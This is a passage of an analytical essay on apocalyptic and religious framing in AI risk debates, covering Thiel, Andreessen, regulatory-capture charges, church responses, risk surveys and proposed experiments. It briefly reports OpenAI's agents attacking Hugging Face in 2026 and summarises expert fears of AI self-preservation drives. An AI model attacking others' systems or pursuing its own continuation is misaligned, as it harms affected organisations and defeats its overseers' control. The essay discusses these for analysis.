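2. A world authority would become a tyranny that nobody could escape.
3. That tyranny would be at least as bad as the catastrophe.
4. Anyone who campaigns for global limits on technology is helping to build it, knowingly or not.

Fear enlarges governments, and Thiel's example, the surveillance of money under the Patriot Act of 2001, is a fair one, but it concerns a national government. The best test of his first premise is nuclear war, which has frightened people for eighty years. Albert Einstein campaigned for a world government, and in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. No world government emerged. Instead, there is a treaty with international inspections, and nine states have nuclear weapons.

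The second premise is more plausible, since nobody could emigrate from a world state. But the treaty that Yudkowsky's institute drafted would not create one. It restricts large computer clusters and research into more capable AI, and leaves nearly all other science alone. Thiel could reply that it also lets members bomb facilities in countries that never signed. He has a better case against Bostrom, who argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future technologies might be survivable only with global governance and extremely intrusive surveillance. Bostrom also warned that such powers could entrench a tyranny.

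Bostrom and Thiel are closer on the third premise than the word "legionnaire" suggests. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it covers an inescapable world tyranny. Judging a policy therefore requires estimating how much it raises or lowers each risk. If a treaty lowered the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and raised the risk of permanent tyranny by 1, Thiel should oppose it only if he thinks the tyranny would be more than five times as bad as extinction. The reports of his lectures contain no such estimates.

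Racing to build AI could also produce the tyranny Thiel warns about. OpenAI's founders feared an "AGI dictatorship", and in the happier ending of *AI 2027* a small group holds enormous power. If a race is more likely than regulation to produce a world ruler, limiting AI would help prevent the Antichrist's rise.

Thiel's theory gives little guidance on such choices. He uses the Greek term *katechon* for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and says the United States is the natural candidate for both roles. He declined to offer his listeners a "systematic formula" for what to do and told them to think for themselves. He was more definite about tax treaties, sanctions and international bank transfers. "It's become quite difficult to hide one's money," he complained, and he connected this with the mark of the beast in Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell.

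### What theologians and other critics replied

Michael Christensen, a theologian writing for USC Dornsife, points out that Paul never explains what the restraining force is. Thiel can therefore identify it with America, but the text supports that reading no more than it supports identifying it with the United Nations.

Another objection draws on the work of René Girard, the French thinker who taught Thiel. Girard held that people copy one another's desires, become rivals, and then make peace by turning on a scapegoat. He thought the Bible exposes this mechanism. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, an essay in Genealogies of Modernity, argues that Girard's ideas can't be used to make violence and control holy. They also fit badly with calling a young climate activist a servant of ultimate evil.

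Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, who objected that Thiel in practice turns any attempt to regulate AI into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, similarly argues that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Lichtenberg also finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel.

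Thiel does gain from light regulation, but there is good evidence that he means what he says. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced him to the katechon decades ago, long before there was an AI industry to protect. Thiel also took his lectures to Innsbruck at his own expense to be criticised by about twenty theologians, who were not impressed. He could have found an easier audience if he had only wanted a pretext for deregulation. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* cites a report in the Austrian magazine *Falter* that he planned four sessions of four hours each.

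Thiel's argument against world government has the same form as the AI warnings he attacks. He describes a permanent disaster, says it may come this century, gives no probability, and asks people to give up something useful to avoid it. Someone who rejects that reasoning when Yudkowsky applies it to AI needs a separate reason to accept it from Thiel.

### Andreessen's promise of rescue

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He called AI "quite possibly the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created" (quoted in Shin, 2023, in Fortune). He predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, that the economy would boom, and that wars would kill fewer people. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which covers technology and markets in general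 and includes a list of "patron saints" and a section headed "The Enemy". The interviewer at Faster, Please! said he had yet to find a word in it he disagreed with.

The manifesto claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". Yudkowsky made much the same argument in 2000, citing 150,000 deaths a day as a reason to hurry.

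The claim about lives is partly right, because some people would die during a delay whom AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen's argument therefore holds only if the risk is almost zero or the delay would barely reduce it.

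Andreessen thinks the risk of AI deciding to kill people is almost zero. In his view the idea is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He asks those who disagree: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" These are good questions, and Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World* also raises the question of how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. In 2023 there were few answers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it made no difference to Hugging Face whether code can really "want" things. Andreessen's own thesis also lacks a test, because he doesn't say what would show that AI is failing to save the world.

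He explains the demand for rules with a story economists tell about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported it because they thought drink was sinful, and bootleggers supported it because it let them sell liquor without legal competition. In AI, he says, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and free, open-source models. In his account, the Baptists' arguments help the bootleggers get the law they want.

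This is a useful warning about who writes the details of a law. It doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong, because a company can profit from a rule that also saves lives, as seat belt makers do. The warning also applies to Andreessen, who ends his essay by calling AI's builders heroes and saying his firm is thrilled to back as many of them as it can.

The test from the opening section separates the two men.

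| | Turning point | Near | Total stake | Camps | Agent | World after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel's lectures | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | no |
| *Why AI Will Save the World* | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Thiel nearly meets the criteria, falling short only because "this century" might mean a date as distant as 2090. Andreessen's texts don't meet them, even though they include saints, heroes and enemies. He compares AI to electricity and the microchip, which makes it the latest in a series of inventions, with more to come. His language is salvific, but he describes a history that keeps improving and doesn't end.

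### Cult or cartel?

Critics of AI safety advocates tend to accuse them either of belonging to a cult and believing something absurd, or of frightening people on purpose to get favourable rules.

Matthew Adelstein, who defends effective altruism, laughed off the first charge in Fortune (2025), saying he would like to see the cult devoted to "saving 50,000 lives a year". This is a poor answer, since a group can give generously and still be a cult. The better answer is that cults isolate their members and punish them for leaving. Brennan found a few groups like that around the rationalist community, but most people who worry about AI have ordinary jobs and argue with one another in public.

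Opponents of the AI industry direct the charge at the industry itself. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why society is betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs" about AGI. She describes AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings, which makes the belief sound stranger than it is, because a machine could match people at most intellectual work without being any of those things.

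David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the second charge in response to an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published on 13 October 2025, Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", a phrase quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Sacks replied the next day. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

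The Decoder reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan reported that Amodei published a rebuttal the following week and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. Three months later, Amodei criticised other people's "quasi-religious" warnings.

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. To prove that this happened, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic's warnings led to the state laws and that those laws favour Anthropic over smaller rivals. The main state law that Anthropic supported, California's SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so hardly any start-up has to comply with them. The law mostly requires things Anthropic was already doing, which gives it a small cost advantage over a large competitor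 that wasn't. Many other state bills dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, which have little to do with Clark's fears.

The charge returned in September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for a slowdown. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, said he didn't want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Brock (2026), in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, reports that he also criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding groups that campaign for stronger regulation. Lonsdale owns a small stake in Anthropic, so he would profit a little from the oligopoly he describes, which makes his criticism more credible. But he also runs a venture capital firm, and stronger regulation could hurt start-ups like those it backs.

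There is some evidence of organised persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to warn about AI. The industry was also paying for persuasion, through political funds that oppose restrictions.

Palantir's leaders disagree about what is wrong with the warnings. In the same fortnight as Lonsdale's remarks, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, dismissed them as a science-fiction fantasy (Bolt, 2026, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*). Its chief executive, Alex Karp, suggested that the labs wanted the government to limit their liability when something goes wrong (Novak, 2026, *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*). Including those from Thiel and Lonsdale, there are four explanations: unwitting service to the Antichrist,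 a bid for oligopoly, a fantasy and a legal manoeuvre. Different people may have different motives, but it is inconsistent to claim both that the labs are cynically inventing the danger and that they sincerely believe in a fantasy.

It is harder to show that any of this changed policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, after Congress had declined to pass a ban on them (Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*). The order's stated reasons include the burden that fifty sets of rules place on start-ups, which was also Sacks's complaint, and it gave Sacks a part in drafting a national law to replace the state laws. But it doesn't mention Anthropic's supposed fear-mongering or a cult. By March 2026, with elections approaching, Trump was accepting some regulation, such as protections for children.

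### One Bible, several policies

In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV warns against repeating Babel, the tower in Genesis whose builders wanted to reach heaven. Such a project "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency", according to a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate* (2026). Babel is a less final image than the Antichrist, because history continues after the project fails and its builders scatter.

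Some of the encyclical's intended readers were unimpressed. Creative Good (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from A.G.I. House, a $68 million mansion near San Francisco where AI enthusiasts meet. People there doubted that Leo would influence Silicon Valley, but wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem".

Leo has also called for stronger regulation of AI. RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?* contrasts this position with Thiel's. Rules that bind companies in every country would need international institutions to apply them, and Thiel fears such institutions. He and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the Antichrist in the religious journal *First Things* in July 2026. Lichtenberg cites reports that Thiel now sees Leo as unwittingly serving the same cause.

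In a passage quoted by TORCH, an Oxford research centre, Pope Leo warns of "oligopolistic control" of AI. He wants stronger rules to restrain the oligopoly. Lonsdale also talks about oligopoly, but he thinks that rules would create it.

American Protestants are also divided. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, wants believers to help shape AI. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), he describes joining leaders of several faiths at the Vatican to sign a statement of five ethical principles, including accuracy. An essay reposted by Crosby (2026) shares the Pope's image of Babel but reads the story as more about panic than arrogance, with people trying to completely control a frightening world. On that reading, rushing to ban AI could be as Babel-like as rushing to build it. The English biblical scholar N. T. Wright considers speculation about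 the Antichrist a "very American" concern, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), but he still urges Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibilities to machines.

Other preachers connect AI directly to the Book of Revelation. "AI wants to be God," Joseph Hutchinson told his Baptist congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson has preached for some fifty years and has never met as much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy, as he now hears about AI, Higgins (2026) reports in *AI Has a God Problem* for *The Wall Street Journal*. He said the anxiety comes from hearing others "projecting doom and despair", and that the more people hear this, the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. This is one pastor's impression, but it suggests that some listeners take the labs' warnings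 as confirmation of a prophecy they already believed.

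## Whether end-of-the-world beliefs track risk estimates and policy views

A churchgoer who thinks AI fulfils a prophecy in Revelation might want the government to stop it, or might decide that nobody can stop what God has planned. A team led by the psychologist Matthew Billet has studied how beliefs about the end of the world relate to such attitudes towards global risks in general, not just AI.

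### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier studies mostly asked people whether the end was near. Billet, White and colleagues suspected that other parts of the belief mattered too. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), they ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada and developed a 25-item questionnaire. It measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they expect it to be good or bad.

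In mid-2025 the team gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also rated their support for three extreme responses: devoting 10 percent of US GDP to the risk, instituting martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order (quoted from the paper in Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

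Overall, 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, but they may not have had the same event in mind. Billet says in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet.

People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and supported extreme action more strongly. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it supported extreme action less. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that these beliefs still predicted responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

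UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet as saying that people who expect the world to end soon "care deeply", whereas earlier research had suggested that they care less about the future. People who felt they had some control over the end were more willing to accept drastic government intervention.

The effects were moderate. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-the-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 percent in how much risk they would tolerate. Severity ratings predicted from these beliefs would correlate with the real ratings at about 0.39, the square root of 0.15. That is respectable for a psychological survey, but most of the variation has other sources.

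### How far the results apply to AI

The five groups were similar in size, so only about 280 participants considered technological risks. That category included both AI and disinformation, so participants in that group who wanted extreme action may have been thinking about disinformation rather than AI.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a kind of risk but could not assign them beliefs, so they can't tell whether the beliefs affected the ratings. The ratings could easily have affected the beliefs instead. Somebody who reads about nuclear weapons and concludes that war is likely will probably start to think that the end is near and that humans will cause it. Petrova opens by writing that apocalyptic narratives "dictate" whether people want to prevent crises, which is too strong, as she acknowledges later in the article.

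People's support for martial law is weak evidence of their views on AI regulation. The choice of which extreme actions to ask about may also explain why people who expected the end of the world to be a good thing gave more support to extreme action against the risks. This result puzzled the researchers, since one might expect such people to wait. Overthrowing the social order could appeal to anyone who wants a new world, whatever the threat. If that explains the result, the effect should shrink or vanish in an analysis of the spending measure alone.

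The evidence is no clearer for climate change, a better-studied risk. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on eschatology and climate attitudes as mixed, and cites young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse meant a possibility of renewal.

The participants were members of the public. Nearly all AI researchers who fear extinction expect people and their machines to cause it, so whether someone expects a human or a divine cause can't explain much of the disagreement among them.

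### What AI experts estimate

In 2023, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered this version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90 percent running from 0 to 70 percent.

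The question has no deadline, and it counts a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. Critics have suspected that the result depends on such details. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and that the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. The median was therefore fairly stable, though it doubled in one version of the question.

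The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) for new predictions every month. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers answers from 19 May to 10 June. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million people, but could fall far short of extinction. The experts gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by then.

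| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who agree with every number in this table could still have very different p(doom)s. Someone sure that progress will be rapid would put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent, while someone sure that it will be slow would put it at 2 percent. Nearness, one of the six marks of eschatological framing, can raise a person's estimate through ordinary reasoning, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. A researcher who writes that the end is near and gives a high probability may be reasoning consistently.

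A group can also give higher risk estimates and still be more optimistic about AI overall. The panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the public gave 35 percent. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

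The panel gave its estimates before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so they may already be out of date.

People may also be repeating one another's numbers. Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher estimates, which might reflect better knowledge of what AI can do, but Kauk thinks the models are mostly repeating what people have published. Similar p(doom) estimates from several chatbots may therefore come from the same polls rather than from independent judgments.

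### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

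Many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. Field reports that 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a person can worry about a 2 percent risk and also think that people who put it at 50 percent are overstating it.

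Field also found that many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. Experts who knew the idea better tended to agree less that the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

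This may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The correlation is also weak, explaining about 5 percent of the variation, and part of it may only reflect who belongs to the AI safety community. When asked to rate their agreement that the risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

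In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each argument into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and judged that the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs.

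Most of the disagreement was about forecasts and causes. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of catastrophe below 1 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine counts as real.

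Optimists and pessimists on this podcast didn't differ most over values, though one might expect them to if fear of AI were mainly a religious temperament. However, speakers' stated reasons may differ from their private ones, and speakers often left their values unstated, so the language models had to infer about 43 percent of the value judgements. The method also removes tone, because it turns a claim about Judgment Day and a dry sentence with the same content into the same premise.

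In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three recurring debates: whether people design AI or its abilities emerge from massive computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. The debate about tools and minds closely resembles Field's two clusters, which makes it more likely that the clusters are real. But they set out to develop a theory, not to test one, so their study doesn't show whether calling AI a mind raises anyone's estimate of the risk.

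### Do talks and texts change estimates?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with his co-author Greg Kestin, who moderated the event, and took questions. The median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

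The median exaggerates the change because participants could choose only among seven ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 participants gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

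The audience members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of them did not complete both surveys. There was no control group. Some people may have given higher answers the second time because they knew what the speaker hoped for. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates aren't comparable with those from the 2023 survey. Even if the talk did change minds, the audience encountered the argument, the framing and Soares himself at the same time, and any of them could have been responsible.

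Field ran a more controlled test within his survey by randomly assigning the experts to read one of four texts. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose because it was vivid and emotional. Another was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts' opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect of the reading.

The test could easily have missed a real effect, though. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Before the reading, answers to a typical question had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the five-point scale. With that spread, a comparison of two groups of 22 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one point. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still have missed a modest effect. The texts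 also made different arguments, so a significant result would not have shown that the wording caused it. Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments with the public have the same limitation.

### A correlation that would mislead

No published study appears to link AI researchers' wording to their own estimates of the risk. Field asked experts about their beliefs but did not analyse their writing. Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said but did not match it to the speakers' probability estimates, and Pérez-Urbina's discourse scores cover texts by executives and investors.

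Suppose someone did collect this data for 100 researchers. Fifty are insiders, who belong to the AI safety community and give an average estimate of 30 percent. The other 50 are outsiders, who average 3 percent. Forty of the insiders and five of the outsiders use apocalyptic language. Within each group, those who use it give the same average estimate as those who don't.

| | Use apocalyptic language | Don't use it |
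|---|---|---|
| Insiders, averaging 30% | 40 | 10 |
| Outsiders, averaging 3% | 5 | 45 |
| Average estimate | 27% | 8% |

The average estimate among the 45 people who use the language is (40 × 30 + 5 × 3)/45 = 27 percent. Among the 55 who don't use it, the average is (10 × 30 + 45 × 3)/55, or about 8 percent. Researchers who talk about the apocalypse therefore give estimates more than three times as high, even though the wording has no effect in this example. Insiders pick up the language from one another and have higher estimates for other reasons, such as the papers they have read or the worries that led them to join.

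Comparing people only within their own group is the obvious remedy, but it can hide a real effect. Yudkowsky decided how he would spend his life after reading Vinge's account of the Singularity. If dramatic writing draws people into the community, and they raise their risk estimates after joining, the writing has affected those estimates. Suppose ten of the 50 insiders would have remained outsiders without the writing, with estimates of 3 percent instead of 30. The writing has then raised the average for all 100 researchers by 2.7 percentage points, but a comparison within groups would still show no effect.

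### Similar estimates, different policies

Several prominent people give roughly similar risk estimates but support different policies. Even if people's wording reliably tracked their estimates, a reader could not infer from it which policies they support.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade | Works on alignment at Anthropic |
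| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | Runs Anthropic; rejects a halt but supports a coordinated slowdown |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Supports prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe; urges safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs |

The figures for Amodei and Bengio come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of the treaty that MIRI's governance team drafted. The paper cites Amodei's estimate as evidence for the kind of halt he rejects.

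The estimates in the table are for different outcomes, so they are only loosely comparable. Lists of p(doom)s often omit the outcomes, and they can also disagree about the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50 percent. A researcher who correlated estimates from such a list with people's wording could get a different result by choosing a different list.

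People with the same risk estimate can disagree about policy because they expect different things to work. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20 percent and have time for only one project. Both think that safety research at a lab would cut the risk to 15 percent, and that a successful campaign for a halt would cut it to 2 percent. One gives the campaign a 10 percent chance of success. For her, campaigning leaves an expected risk of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 percent, so she joins the lab. The other gives it a 40 percent chance, which leaves 12.8 percent, so he campaigns. Neither decision depends on the language they use about AI.

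Some people who disagree about policy also give very different estimates of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's estimate of disaster at above 95 percent, and someone that certain has little reason to keep building. But Bengio's support for a prohibition shows that a person can favor a similar policy with a much lower estimate.

### Separating wording, belief and membership

A study that could tell these influences apart would have to vary each one independently.

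To test the effect of wording, researchers would randomly assign people to read the same forecast in plain or apocalyptic prose. The apocalyptic version would add religious imagery, divide people into two camps and present someone as the rescuer. Both versions would need the same turning point, date and stakes, because changing those would change the forecast. Koçak and colleagues' premise-labelling method could help check that only the wording differed.

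The same experiment could also vary what readers believe about the risk. Half the readers of each version would see the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 10 percent by 2100 if progress is rapid, along with reasons to expect rapid progress. The other half would see the 2 percent estimate for slow progress and reasons to expect that. With these four groups, researchers could compare the effect of apocalyptic wording with the effect of a more alarming forecast without telling anyone anything false.

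Before and after reading, participants would estimate the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 and rate specific policies, such as a six-month pause, a treaty banning superintelligence, compulsory safety testing and no new rules. If the apocalyptic version increased support for a treaty but did not change the risk estimates, the wording would be changing policy views without making the catastrophe seem more likely.

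The experiment would need far more people than Field's. Answers to the 2023 question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so researchers would need about 330 people for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. If people's answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer would reduce this to about 120. Testing safety researchers, other AI researchers and the public separately would require that many people for each wording in each group, and it might be hard to find 240 willing safety researchers.

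Group membership is harder to vary, because researchers can't randomly assign people to join a community. But some fellowships and courses in AI safety may have more suitable applicants than places. Organisers could admit the strongest as usual and hold a lottery among those near the cut-off. Before the lottery and again a year later, researchers would ask everyone in it for their risk estimates and policy views, and have them write a short essay about the future of AI. Someone would remove all names and probabilities from the essays, and coders who didn't know who had won would then score them.

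If the winners' use of apocalyptic language and their risk estimates both rose compared with the losers', membership would be changing both. That could produce a correlation like the one in the invented example even if wording alone had no effect. If only the language changed, members would be learning a way of speaking from the community, and critics who infer beliefs from it would often be wrong. The lottery would still leave out people with no interest in AI safety, because they would never have applied.
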